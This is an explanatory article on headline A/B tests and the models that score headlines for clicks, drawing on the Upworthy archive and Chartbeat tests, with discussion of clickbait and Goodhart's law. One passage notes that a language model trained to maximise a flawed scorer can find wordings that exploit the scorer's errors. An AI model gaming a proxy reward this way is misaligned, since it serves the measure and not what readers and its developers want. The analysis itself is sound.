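# Models that predict which headlines get clicked, and the dispute over clickbait

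## Clicks, headline tests and clickbait

Online news sites can count how many times they show each headline and how many readers click on it. Many show different readers different headlines for the same article to find out which wording draws more clicks. Researchers have used the records of these experiments to train models that predict from the wording how well a headline will attract clicks. Editors can use such a model to choose between two drafts, social media platforms can use it to decide which stories their users see, and developers can use it to train a language model to write headlines.

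People disagree about whether choosing headlines to get more clicks is good for news. Articles can't inform people who don't open them, so publishers have a clear reason to look for wording that gets them read. Critics worry that publishers who chase clicks will end up with clickbait, meaning headlines that attract clicks by hiding the point of the story or promising more than it delivers.

### Why publishers want clicks

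Clicks bring in advertising revenue and can lead readers to subscribe, as Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde (2021) describe in *Anticipating Attention*. Advertisers pay more for a page that more people view. Subscription revenue comes more slowly. Many people open an article, some of them come back, and a few eventually pay. In a survey of 280 digital leaders in 51 countries and territories for the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), 76% named subscription and membership as a revenue focus, 68% named display advertising, and 64% named native advertising, which imitates the look of editorial content.

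Advertising and subscriptions reward slightly different headlines. A reader who leaves in irritation after ten seconds has still loaded the advertisements, but is unlikely to subscribe. Publishers that depend on subscriptions therefore have more reason to avoid disappointing readers than those that depend on advertising. Both still need the click first, and editors can count clicks within the hour.

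Clicks have also become scarcer. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, report that traffic to top US news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million visits in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. They blame technology companies for moving users from search and social media to AI interfaces. Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites worldwide fell by a third in the year to November 2025, but the Reuters Institute could not say how much of that was due to the AI summaries above Google's results.

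All this makes the headline important. It should both summarise the article and make people want to read it. These aims are fairly easy to reconcile in a printed newspaper, where the article is directly below the headline. On a home page, the headline appears alone and readers have to click to see the article. Hagar and colleagues point out that headline writers used to judge a "good" headline by professional standards of craft and ethics, but that online this judgement tends to merge with what gets the most clicks.

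### A test with three headlines

An *impression* is one showing of a headline to a reader. The *click-through rate* is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions. In a *headline test*, or A/B test, a site randomly assigns readers to see different headlines, called *variants*, for the same article and compares the variants' click-through rates. Random assignment means the groups of readers should differ only by chance, so a large gap in click-through rates can be attributed to the wording.

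The archive of Upworthy, an American site launched in 2012, contains 32,487 tests. One concerned fracking (the extraction of gas by fracturing rock) and New York's water. Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) reprint its results in *LOLA*. One headline was "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply". Another offered a way to help keep the state "Un-Fracked In Under 5 Minutes". The last promised to explain why the artist Yoko Ono was "The Only Thing Standing Between New York And Catastrophic Gas Fracking".

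| Headline | Impressions | Clicks | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water supply | 2,675 | 15 | 0.56% |
| Five minutes | 2,639 | 19 | 0.72% |
| Yoko Ono | 2,734 | 34 | 1.24% |

The Yoko Ono headline drew more than twice the click-through rate of the water-supply headline. But these are small numbers of clicks, and two identical headlines would rarely get exactly the same count. The usual check is a two-proportion test, which divides the gap between two rates by the size of gap that luck alone typically produces:

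z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two click-through rates, n₁ and n₂ are the impressions, and p is the click-through rate for both headlines combined. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a real difference, because luck alone would produce a z that far from zero only 5% of the time.

The Yoko Ono and water supply headlines together got 49 clicks in 5,409 impressions, a pooled rate of 0.91%. Their click rates differ by 0.68 percentage points, whereas chance alone would typically produce a gap of 0.26 points, so z is 2.65. Two equally attractive headlines would differ by that much less than 1% of the time. Between the five-minute and water supply headlines, z is only 0.73, and chance would produce a gap at least that big nearly half the time. The Yoko Ono headline also beat the five-minute headline, but z is 1.94, just below the usual 1.96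 cutoff for significance at the 5% level.

The test shows that the Yoko Ono wording beat the plain one, but it provides almost no evidence about how the other two compare. If 0.56% and 0.72% were the true rates, a test would need roughly 39,000 impressions per headline to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the median at Upworthy was 3,117.

The arithmetic also holds only if the size of the test is fixed beforehand. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Upworthy Research Archive* that Upworthy's editors instead watched the counts come in, stopped a test when they had seen enough, and sometimes published a headline other than the winner. Stopping a test when the numbers look decisive lets through more leads that are due to chance than the 5% rule suggests.

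### From test results to a headline scorer

A *headline scorer* is a model that learns from past reader behaviour to predict a new headline's engagement as a number. (*Engagement* covers clicks and other recorded actions, such as likes, comments, shares and time spent.) In one of the simpler designs that Ye and colleagues tried, an existing language model turns each headline into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures something of its meaning and style. A linear regression then finds the weights on those numbers that best reproduce the click-through rates in thousands of old tests. Given new headlines for one article, the scorer uses these weights to predict a rate for each and picks the headline with the highest.

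Researchers keep some of the headline tests out of training so they can check whether the scorer has learned anything. *Pair accuracy* is how often it picks the more-clicked of two headlines, where guessing gets 50%. *Top-1 accuracy* is how often it picks the most-clicked headline out of all the variants in a test, where guessing among four variants gets 25%. Survey respondents did no better than chance when Ye and colleagues showed them pairs of headlines whose click-through rates differed significantly and asked which was catchier.

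A scorer has four main uses. An editor can use it to choose between drafts without running a live test, which would show the losing headlines to some readers. A writing tool can display the score as a journalist types, so that the journalist learns what raises it. A platform can rank a feed by predicted engagement, which involves comparing different articles, and hardly anyone may see a story with a low score. A developer can use the score as a reward when training a language model to write headlines, which shifts the model towards whatever scores well.

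A flawed scorer can do more damage when it is used to train a language model than when it chooses among four drafts. The worst draft it can choose is still a headline that some editor was willing to publish. A model trained on its scores may find wordings that no editor would have written and that score well only because the scorer is wrong about them.

### Withholding and exaggerating

*The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) treats curiosity as a kind of deprivation. People notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know, and this bothers them until they close it. On this *information-gap theory*, curiosity is intense, short-lived and tied to impulsive behaviour, and satisfying it tends to disappoint. The theory fits the experience of clicking on clickbait that one half expects to regret.

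*When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) reviews trivia experiments in which people were most curious about an answer when they were about half sure of it, and less curious when they had no idea or were already confident. Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley gave headline writers similar advice in 2012: "Too vague, and nobody cares. Too specific, and nobody needs to click." Publishers use the term *curiosity gap* for the difference between what a headline tells readers and what it makes them want to know.

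Upworthy had an early success with this technique when it put the caption "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got" on a video whose earlier caption was "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family". The video drew 17 million views. That example has no control group, and controlled experiments are less encouraging. Of nine published results that Aubin Le Quéré and Matias collected, three favoured plainer headlines, two favoured the curiosity style and four showed no clear difference.

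The word "This" in the new caption is a *forward reference*, which points to something the reader can identify only by opening the article. Blom and Hansen (2015), in *Click bait*, searched 100,000 headlines from ten Danish news sites for forward references and linked their regular use to commercial pressure and tabloid style. Scott, in *You Won't Believe What's in this Paper!*, draws on their study to list the forms the device takes, which include pronouns used without naming the person ("she"), definite articles ("the answer"), questions, commands and omitted words.

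The word "clickbait" covers both headlines that withhold a fact and headlines that exaggerate one. One of Scott's examples, "Someone Calculated How Rich Harry Potter Was And The Answer is Surprising", withholds the figure, though the article may well supply it. Another, "12 Mind-blowing Ways to Eat Polenta", mainly exaggerates, since the link led to twelve fairly ordinary recipes. Ben Smith, then editor-in-chief of BuzzFeed, wanted to reserve the word for headlines that trick the reader or promise something the article doesn't deliver, and argued that by this standard BuzzFeed did not publish clickbait. By his definition, the Harry Potter headline is not clickbait if the article gives the figure and it is in fact surprising. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* makes a similar distinction, testing question clickbait and exaggerated clickbait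 as separate conditions alongside accurate headlines.

Sensational subject matter is also distinct from clickbait. Scott quotes a long *Daily Mail* headline about J.K. Rowling's court case against a former assistant. The headline is celebrity gossip, but it gives away the whole story, and Scott does not count it as clickbait.

Withholding is usually visible in the headline itself, as an unexplained "this" or a missing number, but detecting exaggeration requires comparing the headline with the article. An automatic scorer trained only on headlines and click counts can't make that comparison. The Yoko Ono headline, for example, raises a question and also makes a very large claim for one person, and its 34 clicks don't show whether the article supported that claim.

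### What a click leaves out

The central worry about clicks as a measure is that readers decide whether to click before they read the article. In Upworthy's tests, as Ye and colleagues note, people saw the headline, sometimes with an image, and reached the article only after clicking, so its content could not affect the count. A click-through rate therefore measures how attractive the headline made the article seem. Assessing whether the article delivered what the headline led readers to expect would require other measures, such as how long people spend reading or whether they come back.

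Clicks are an unreliable guide even to what interests people. Groot Kormelink and Costera Meijer (2018), in *What clicks actually mean*, asked 56 news users to think aloud while they browsed, and found 30 distinct reasons for clicking or not clicking. The American Press Institute's *Why we click on news stories* gives some of them. People clicked on a name they half recognised or a story that irritated them. They passed over stories because the page might load slowly, because a video would use some of their data allowance, or because they were on the way to work. They also skipped news that seemed too disheartening, which fits a later extension of information-gap theory. As Wilson (2024) describes it in *Curiosity and information-seeking behaviour*, people seek information when they expect a neutral or pleasant answer and avoid it when they expect a bad enough one.

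The study is small and Dutch, and people are not always right about their own motives, so it cannot be used to estimate how common each reason is. But it includes clear cases of people caring about a story and not clicking on it, and a few such cases are enough to establish that this happens.

Some participants did not click because the headline had already told them most of what they wanted to know, even on subjects that interested them greatly. This is a particular problem for headline tests because variants differ in how much they give away, so a headline can lose because it summarised the story well. Random assignment deals with other reasons for not clicking, such as slow connections and short commutes, which should affect every variant about equally.

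Relying on a measure like clicks leads to a problem that economists call Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The better-known wording, which FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law* credits to Strathern in 1997, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

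Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens, all of which have a counterpart in headlines. The simplest is noise. The measure M equals G + error, where G is what one actually wants, so choosing the highest M selects for both a high G and a lucky error. If G and the error follow bell curves of equal width, on average only half of a winner's lead in M is a lead in G. For this reason, the 1.24% measured for the Yoko Ono headline probably overstates even the headline's future click rate.

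More data reduces noise but not the other three problems. A relationship that held among ordinary headlines may break down among the extreme ones that a search for the highest score finds. Someone may raise the measure without advancing the goal, as an editor does by rewriting the headline of a weak article. Other people may respond to the measure for their own ends, as publishers can once they learn what a feed ranks highly.

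According to Manheim and Garrabrant, how much this matters depends on how strongly the measure is optimized. An editor choosing among four drafts optimizes it far less than a training run that scores thousands of machine-written headlines and adjusts the model each time towards the ones predicted to win.

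## Upworthy's 32,487 headline tests

Upworthy mostly repackaged other people's material. Its staff searched the internet for items they found "awesome, meaningful, and visual", and wrote new headlines for the ones they thought could reach more people. In a 2012 slide deck quoted in Nieman Lab's *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks* (2023), the company told its editors to write 25 headlines for every item. It warned them that the 24th would be bad, but said the 25th might be "a gift from the headline gods". The company reasoned that writers use up the obvious headlines early and become more inventive once they are desperate.

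Editors then picked a few of the most promising headlines and tested them on visitors to the site. Each variant was a "package" of a headline and an image, sometimes with a short excerpt. The site ran one test at a time, and its software randomly chose which package each visitor's browser loaded. Matias and colleagues, who interviewed former staff, describe a dashboard where editors could follow impressions, clicks and a figure labelled "significance". This figure compared a package's click-through rate with those of packages from earlier tests on the same pages, unlike an ordinary significance test, and the engineers kept changing the formula. An editor who disliked the results could write new headlines and start again.

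By the end of 2013, Facebook users were sharing Upworthy's articles more often than those of all mainstream US media combined. Other publishers copied the style, and in 2015 Koechley joked, "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". Nobody can tell from the tests how much of this success came from testing, because Upworthy tested every article and left no untested ones for comparison.

### What the archive contains

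Good Worldwide, which merged with Upworthy in 2017, gave the test records to researchers. The public archive runs from 24 January 2013 to 30 April 2015. It holds 150,817 variants, which drew about 8.2 million clicks from 538 million impressions, an overall click-through rate of 1.52%.

The archive gives each variant's headline, date, impressions and clicks. It has a code for each image but not the image itself, and no information about individual readers or what they did after clicking.

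The archive also contains fewer than 32,487 headline comparisons, because many tests varied only the image. Robertson and colleagues, whose study of negative words is described below, started with 22,743 of the tests and had 12,448 left after removing those without at least two different headlines.

Matias and colleagues released the data in stages to guard against false discoveries. Anyone who checks hundreds of words against thousands of tests will find some that, by chance, seem to attract clicks. Researchers first received an exploratory set of 4,873 tests, which they used to develop hypotheses. They received the confirmatory set of 22,743 tests only after submitting a plan for peer review. Matias and colleagues held back the remaining 4,871.

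### The fault in the randomisation

In 2023 a researcher pointed out that impressions in some of Upworthy's tests were divided among the variants much less evenly than chance would explain. If software assigns visitors to four variants at random, each variant should get close to a quarter of the impressions.

According to Matias (2024), the archive's creators think the most likely cause of the imbalance is a fault in the cache, a service that stores copies of web pages to help a site handle surges in traffic. The cache probably stored a page containing one variant and served that copy to every visitor until it expired, then did the same with another variant. The evidence is indirect, since Upworthy's former engineers could not identify a specific change that would have caused the fault. But the imbalance depended on the time of day a test began, as expected if an expiring cache were responsible.

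The fault matters because people who saw different headlines would have been visiting at different times, and Upworthy's audience could change quickly. Staff told Matias and colleagues that when an article about a celebrity was spreading on social media, the celebrity's fans could temporarily make up most of the people in a test. If one headline ran during such a surge and another ran after it, a difference in their click-through rates might reflect the change in audience rather than the wording.

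The problem affected tests from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014. In *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues put the number of tests at risk at 7,004, or 22% of the total. The archive's documentation now discourages researchers from using these tests for confirmatory work. The loss is unfortunate because the period includes November 2013, when Upworthy drew about 80 million visitors.

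Matias and his co-authors alerted seven teams that had published causal research using the archive. The teams repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of their findings changed materially. Matias acknowledges that this was expected, because a pattern found across more than 25,000 tests usually remains when a few thousand are removed. A single test from those months is much less trustworthy, because there are no other tests to average out its fault.

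### Negative words

The best-known finding from the archive is that negative words attract clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, counted positive and negative words in 53,699 headlines using a standard dictionary that sorts words into categories. They then fitted a regression to the clicks, accounting for which test each headline belonged to, its length and its reading difficulty. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

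These are relative changes, so a 2.3% rise takes a click-through rate of 1.50% to about 1.53%, or roughly 35 more clicks per 100,000 impressions. Upworthy's variants averaged only about 3,570 impressions each, so a negative word would have added about one click to a typical variant. An editor would need around two million impressions per headline to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in a single test. The researchers could detect the effect only because they pooled thousands of tests.

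Real headlines for the same story often differ by much more. In one test, about a little girl's answers to questions about five cartoons, the best headline had a click-through rate of 1.10% and the worst 0.66%. The best ended "It Still Crushed Me", and the worst included the phrase "Incredibly Troubling About The World We Live In". Both headlines are gloomy, but almost every word is different.

That example also points to a weakness in all the research on word effects. Upworthy randomly assigned readers to headlines, but writers chose the words. A writer who chose "awful" may also have written a more specific headline, or told the story from a different angle. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences but could not adjust for everything a writer might change. Their result is good evidence that headlines containing negative words drew slightly more clicks, but weaker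 evidence that adding such a word to an existing headline would have the same effect.

Counting words is also a crude way to measure tone. "Pretty" was the second most common positive word in the sample, but it isn't positive in a phrase like "pretty much". Robertson and colleagues got similar results with two other dictionaries, so a few misclassified words are less likely to explain the finding.

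A second team reached the same conclusion about negative words by a different method. In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) compared the features of 24,333 pairs of headlines for the same article and image, and found that negative words were more common in the winners. Positive words showed no clear effect, so the claim that they put readers off is less secure. Both teams finished before the correction, then repeated their work without the faulty tests and got nearly identical results. But they used the same archive, so their agreement can't show that readers elsewhere behave the same way.

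Robertson and colleagues expected words associated with anger, fear and sadness all to attract clicks, but only those associated with sadness did. Fear and joy both reduced clicks slightly, and anger had no clear effect. These results don't support the view that more alarming headlines get more clicks. The researchers suggest that anger and fear may matter more when people decide what to share, because sharing is public while clicking is private. This is plausible, but the archive has no data on shares to test it.

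### Simple words and numerals

Research on simple language has the advantage of data from a second publisher. In *Reading dies in complexity*, Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024) analysed 22,664 Upworthy tests and 7,371 tests of 19,926 headlines that *The Washington Post* ran between March 2021 and December 2022. They scored each headline's simplicity on four measures: how common its words were, how easy it was to read, how informal its style was, and how many characters it had.

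Within each test, they compared the simplest and most complex headlines to see whether a bigger gap in simplicity went with a bigger gap in click-through rate. It did, but only slightly, with a correlation of 0.055 at the *Post* and 0.022 at Upworthy. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation that simplicity accounted for, about 0.3% at the *Post* and 0.05% at Upworthy.

Shulman and colleagues argue that small effects matter to a large publisher. They calculate that if 70 million monthly visitors each consider three stories, raising the click-through rate from 2.0% to 2.1% brings in over 200,000 more readers. The arithmetic is right, but they assumed the rise of 0.1 percentage points for illustration.

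One pair of *Post* headlines shows what the researchers mean by "simple." "Meghan and Harry are talking to Oprah. Here’s why they shouldn’t say too much" beat "Are Meghan and Harry spilling royal tea to Oprah? Don’t bet on it." The winner uses plainer words, but it is 11 characters longer and, like a curiosity headline, holds back its reasons. In the study, length made no clear difference at the *Post*, and longer headlines did better at Upworthy, contrary to a summary one of the researchers wrote for Nieman Lab (2024), which says shorter headlines won more clicks.

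The researchers also ran an experiment in which 524 people recruited online chose which of ten headlines they would read. About 69% picked one of the target headlines when these were in simple language, compared with 44% when they were in complex language. The difference was far bigger than in the live tests, where readers were not paid to consider the headlines. In the same task, 249 people who had signed up for a webinar on effective writing, about half of them current or former journalists, showed no preference for simple headlines. This group also tried to pick the winners of six *Post* tests and got about half right, no better than guessing.

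Peters and colleagues (2026), in *News is better "24/7" than "twenty-four/seven"*, used the same collections of tests to study numerals. Headlines with at least one number written in digits had click-through rates 5.2% higher at Upworthy and 3.6% higher at the *Post*, after adjusting for other features known to affect clicks. An experiment with 765 people helps to test whether numerals attract readers only because they mark list articles or give precise information. Participants preferred headlines with "3" to those with "three" or "several", although "three" is just as precise as "3". They still preferred digits when fonts made the written-out words stand out. The researchers conclude that people take a numeral as a sign that a story contains something worth knowing.

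The table below applies the estimates for individual words and numerals to a headline with a click-through rate of 1.50%.

| Change to the headline | Relative effect | New click-through rate | Change in clicks per 100,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more negative word (Upworthy) | +2.3% | 1.53% | +35 |
| One more positive word (Upworthy) | −1.0% | 1.49% | −15 |
| At least one numeral (Upworthy) | +5.2% | 1.58% | +78 |
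| At least one numeral (*Washington Post*) | +3.6% | 1.55% | +54 |

The Upworthy data in both studies appear to include the faulty months. Each study used 22,664 tests, nearly the whole confirmatory set, and removing the suspect period would have left fewer than 18,000. The study of simple language came out in June 2024, the same month as Matias's account of the problem, and the numerals study came out later. The fault probably didn't produce these results, given how little it changed others. The *Post* tests come from a separate system and are unaffected.

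### How well general advice works

In *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky tested how well an editor could combine such findings into a set of rules, using a much wider range of features. Their 2021 draft lists predictions from earlier research. Studies of how people process text suggest that familiar words and simple grammar should help, while studies of memory suggest that unusual words stand out. Other research covers health, money, sex, references to the senses, and words that hint at missing information.

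Banerjee and Urminsky measured these features with text-analysis software, checked the measures against human judgement, and tested which features affected clicks in Upworthy's tests. The features mattered as a group, but earlier research and industry advice were not always right about whether a given feature would help or hurt. Someone who writes headlines from a list of tips may therefore focus on a feature that affects clicks but use it in the wrong way. The project began before the correction, and theirs is not one of the two teams whose rechecks Matias describes in detail.

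Gligorić and colleagues tested how well eleven simple features predict winners, including negative words, length, reading ease and several kinds of pronoun. Their estimates imply that, other things being equal, a headline containing "I" or "my" would beat one without such a word about 56% of the time. "We" and "our" made a headline less likely to win. They used the exploratory tests to weight the features, and the resulting model picked the winner in 54.4% of the new pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Even among groups of pairs with larger gaps in click-through rate, its accuracy peaked at 58.3%.

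With 24,333 pairs, luck can't plausibly explain the result, but the benefit is so small that an editor would barely notice it. The eleven features did not capture most of what made one Upworthy headline beat another. Researchers have since used the archive to train language models, which can take account of the whole headline, including its subject.

### Too vague or too explicit

General advice may fail partly because the right change depends on the original headline. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias tested this idea for vagueness, hoping to explain why earlier experiments on curiosity headlines had produced conflicting results. They scored headlines for *concreteness*, meaning how easily a reader can picture what the words refer to, using people's ratings of 40,000 English words and phrases from an earlier project. "Tomato" scores 5, the maximum, and "idea" scores 1.62. They also gave names of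 people, places and organisations a 5, then averaged the scores in each headline. These averages correlated at 0.61 with the judgements of 176 people who rated a sample of headlines.

They then analysed 8,977 sets of headlines that shared an article and an image. These came from 17,867 tests, about what remains of the confirmatory set without the faulty months. The estimated effect of making a headline more concrete was:

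effect = 0.168 − 0.058 × C

C is the average concreteness of all the headlines in the test, and the effect is on the log-odds of a click, so a positive effect means more clicks. The effect is zero when C is about 2.9. Below that, more concrete headlines tend to do better, and above it, vaguer ones do.

Among very vague headlines, the model predicts a click-through rate of 0.91% for a relatively concrete headline and 0.86% for a relatively vague one. Among very concrete headlines, it predicts 1.06% for the more concrete headline and 1.17% for the vaguer one. This fits the theory that people are most curious when they know only part of an answer. It also helps explain the conflicting experiments, since researchers who start with very vague headlines should get the opposite result from those who start with very explicit ones.

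However, more concrete wording clearly helped only in the range that covers 8.7% of the tests, and clearly hurt in the range that covers 50.9%. Curiosity gaps can backfire, as the study's title emphasises, but judged by clicks alone, Upworthy's writers gave away too much far more often than too little. The results therefore give more support than the title suggests to the worry that testing rewards withholding information.

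A headline that names a politician gets a high concreteness score for the name alone, so the score partly reflects whether a story is about well-known people. The apparent best level of concreteness comes from comparing tests of vague headlines with tests of concrete ones, and those tests covered different stories. No experiment varied a single story's headline gradually across the full range of concreteness.

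### How far Upworthy can speak for news

The readers in Upworthy's tests were an unusual and mainly American group. The tests ran on the company's own site, so everyone in them had already come to Upworthy, many through a link a friend had shared. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias acknowledge that people who visited a site famous for curiosity headlines may have liked such headlines more than most people do, which could explain why vaguer wording won so often. Readers looking for specific information, such as whether their train is running, might react differently.

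The headlines were also unusual because writers tested only the wordings they thought would do best, with no plain headline for comparison. The archive therefore mostly shows which Upworthy-style headlines beat others. The most common subjects were everyday life and entertainment, and Gligorić and colleagues caution against assuming that the results apply to politics or sport. Robertson and colleagues found that negative words helped in stories about government and the economy, but Upworthy had chosen and packaged those stories for its own readers.

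Tastes may also have changed. Upworthy's click-through rates fell over the period of the archive, and Robertson and colleagues suggest this may be because its style had lost its novelty. They argue that this should make the data representative of many contemporary sites, but it seems at least as good a reason for caution. If readers got used to the style within two years, their responses in 2014 may be a poor guide to how readers respond now, after seeing it for more than a decade.

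The *Washington Post* tests are the best available check on the Upworthy results, because they come from a traditional newspaper and a later period. Simple language and numerals helped at both publishers, but longer headlines had an advantage only at Upworthy. The evidence described here on negative words and concreteness comes only from Upworthy's tests, so an editor elsewhere would need new tests to know whether either effect holds for their readers.

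## Chartbeat: predicting the winner across hundreds of news sites

Chartbeat, an analytics company, sells news publishers a tool for testing headlines on their home pages and section pages. Its test records come from publishers of many sizes and types, whereas the main weakness of the Upworthy archive is that it covers one site with an unusual style. In 2021, Hagar and colleagues, one of whom worked at Chartbeat at the time, published a study that used these records to measure how well a headline's text predicts whether it will win its test. Their methods were simpler than the language models that researchers later trained to predict clicks.

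The full dataset holds 1,023,996 tests run on 1,314 web domains between April 2015 and April 2020. Hagar and colleagues kept 140,918 of them, about one in seven, from 293 domains. They dropped tests that were not in English, tests in which at least one headline got no clicks, and tests of text shorter than three words or longer than 30. They also dropped tests in which Chartbeat's software did not identify a winner with 95% confidence.

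That last filter gives the model cleaner examples to learn from, but it also makes the task easier than an editor's, because an editor with two drafts doesn't know in advance whether readers will clearly prefer one. The researchers therefore expect their model to do worse in real use. The sample is also lopsided, since half the domains ran 19 tests or fewer while a couple ran tens of thousands.

### Lift

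Click-through rates from different tests are hard to compare, because a dull headline at the top of a busy home page may get more clicks per impression than a good one further down. Hagar and colleagues therefore used *lift*, a variant's click-through rate divided by the average rate of all the variants in its test. If three headlines have rates of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.04, the average is 0.04 and the lifts are 0.5, 1.5 and 1.0. In Upworthy's fracking test, the Yoko Ono headline had a lift of 1.48.

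The median winner in the Chartbeat sample had a lift of 1.23, meaning its click-through rate was 23% above the average for its test. Nearly three quarters of the tests had only two headlines. If the winner of such a test has a lift of 1.23, the loser must have a lift of 0.77, so the winner's click-through rate is about 60% higher than the loser's.

### From words to a ranking

The researchers described each headline with 1,212 features. Some recorded its form, such as its length, reading difficulty and parts of speech. Others represented *news values*, the qualities that make journalists think a story is worth covering, such as conflict or surprise. To score surprise, for example, they compiled a list of words related to "surprise" and measured how close in meaning any word in the headline came to any word on the list. Another 825 features marked whether the headline contained particular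 words, and a few recorded the site and the time of the test.

The remaining 300 were an embedding of the headline, which the researchers made by averaging ready-made embeddings of its words. Averaging ignores word order, so "Dog bites man" and "Man bites dog" get the same embedding.

A *random forest*, a collection of 200 decision trees in this case, predicted each headline's lift from these features. Each tree sorts headlines into groups with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a headline contains "this" or whether its average word length is above a certain threshold. The tree's prediction for a new headline is the average lift of the training headlines in the same group. The trees differ because each is trained on a different random sample of headlines and features, and the forest averages their predictions.

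Hagar and colleagues trained the forest on a random 75% of their data and evaluated it on the rest. The forest predicted each variant's lift separately, then ranked the variants in each test by predicted lift. Predicting lifts separately makes the task harder in one respect, because a good headline gets a low lift if it ran against a better one, and the model could not take the rivals into account.

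### How often the model was right

The model picked the winner in 61% of tests with two headlines, 47% with three and 40% with four, compared with 50%, 33% and 25% for random guessing. An editor who relied on it to choose between two headlines would still pick the loser about four times in ten.

To judge how much better predictions could get, the researchers looked at 4,698 repeated tests, in which publishers had run the same set of headlines more than once. Some repeats came from local news sites in the same chain, and some publishers may have wanted to check an earlier result. If wording alone decided the outcome, the same headline would have won every time. In tests with two headlines, the same one won only 74% of the time.

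| Headlines in the test | Guessing | Model | Same winner when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 61% | 74% |
| Three | 33% | 47% | 59% |
| Four | 25% | 40% | 56% |

Hagar and colleagues treat the last column as a rough upper limit on how well any model could predict winners from the text. By that standard, their model achieved about half of the possible improvement over guessing.

The true limit is probably higher, because agreement between two tests is not the same thing as the best possible accuracy. Suppose that the stronger of two headlines has a probability q of winning any one test. Two independent tests will pick the same winner with a probability of:

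q² + (1 − q)²

A perfect scorer would always choose the stronger headline, and its choice would match a test's winner with probability q. If q is the same for every pair of headlines, 74% agreement between two tests means that q is about 85%. This is higher than 74% because the scorer has to match only one test, while a fluke in either of two tests can make them disagree.

The limit would be as low as 74% only if every pair were either a certain win for one headline or a toss-up. Real pairs presumably fall in between, so the limit for two headlines should be between 74% and 85%. If so, the model achieved about a third to a half of the possible improvement. The repeated tests may also have been unusually inconsistent, because only one test in each set had to produce a clear winner.

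A higher limit would help explain why the model matched or slightly exceeded the supposed maximum when the researchers evaluated it on repeated tests alone. They attributed this to the model having data on which site ran each test. Copies of the same test may also have ended up in both the training and evaluation data.

Identical headlines often produced different winners, partly through luck and probably partly because of who was reading, when and on what device. Digiday's *The New York Times is experimenting with mobile-specific headlines* gives an example from early testing at the *Times*. For a story about airlines giving up seat-back entertainment, editors wrote a separate headline for phone users that referred to the device in their hands. That headline, which would have made little sense on a desktop computer, helped bring in 26% more clicks on mobile.

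### "Here", "this" and other weak signals

Hagar and colleagues removed features that did not help the model predict, leaving 136 of the original 1,212. All but nine belonged to the embedding. One of the nine identified the site, and the table gives the correlation between each of the other eight and lift. A correlation of 1 would mean that the feature and lift rank headlines in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

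| Feature | Correlation with lift |
|---|---|
| Contains "this" | 0.052 |
| Contains "here" | 0.045 |
| Surprise | 0.042 |
| Share of very common words ("the", "of") | 0.034 |
| Positive tone | −0.028 |
| Average word length | −0.026 |
| Number of characters | −0.020 |
| Conflict | −0.003 |

All of these are tiny. Even "this", the strongest, accounts for less than 0.3% of the variation in how headlines rank by lift. Conflict showed no clear relationship with lift, although the model used it to some extent in combination with other features. The result for tone agrees with the finding at Upworthy that negative words attract slightly more clicks.

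"Here" and "this" have small effects, but they are typical of clickbait, where they appear in forward references such as "here's why" and "this is how." Years earlier, Chartbeat data scientist Chris Breaux had tested a dozen popular headline rules, such as asking questions and dropping names. He found that most did little to predict clicks, except for using words like "this" and "these" (Poynter, 2015). Breaux also found that long headlines did modestly better, whereas the later study found a very slight advantage for short ones, so advice about length seems especially unreliable.

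Names, places and numbers all dropped out of the model, but they may still affect readers, because the embedding may already have carried much of the same information. The researchers measured how much each group of features mattered by scrambling its values and recording how much worse the model became. By this measure the embedding was about eleven times as important as all the other features combined. But nobody knows how to translate an embedding's individual numbers into advice an editor could follow, such as using the word "this" more often.

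### Why testing can pay when rules do not

These correlations can be weak even when the typical lift is 23%, because a phrase that helps one story may hurt another, and across thousands of stories the gains and losses largely cancel out. A live test doesn't need a general rule, since it only has to find which of a few headlines works best for one story with the readers who happen to be on the site.

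In a test with two headlines whose lifts are 1.23 and 0.77, an editor who chooses at random will get an average lift of 1.00. An editor who follows a scorer that is right 61% of the time will average 0.61 × 1.23 + 0.39 × 0.77, or about 1.05. Once a live test has found the winner, the lift is 1.23. Compared with choosing at random, the scorer therefore brings in about 5% more clicks and the live test about 23% more. This rough calculation assumes that the scorer is equally accurate for large and small gaps between headlines.

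This somewhat overstates the benefit of testing. Some readers see the losing headline during the test, although Chartbeat's software limits the loss by showing the leading headline to more and more of them. The 23% also comes only from tests with clear winners, and falls to 19% when the researchers include less certain ones. Since repeated tests often give different results, part of the measured lift would not last. Even so, testing has a large advantage, and Hagar and colleagues advise newsrooms to keep testing rather than look for general rules.

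Figures from Chartbeat, which sells headline tests, also suggest that editors don't learn to do without them. *Does headline testing lose value over time?* analyzed more than a million tests and found that when a site began testing, a headline other than the original won about 65% of the time, and the winner's average lift in engagement was about 45%. Both figures were the same two years later. But if all headlines were equally good, an alternative would win half of all two-headline tests and two thirds of all three-headline tests, so the 65% mostly suggests that an editor's first idea is no more likely to win than the later ones.

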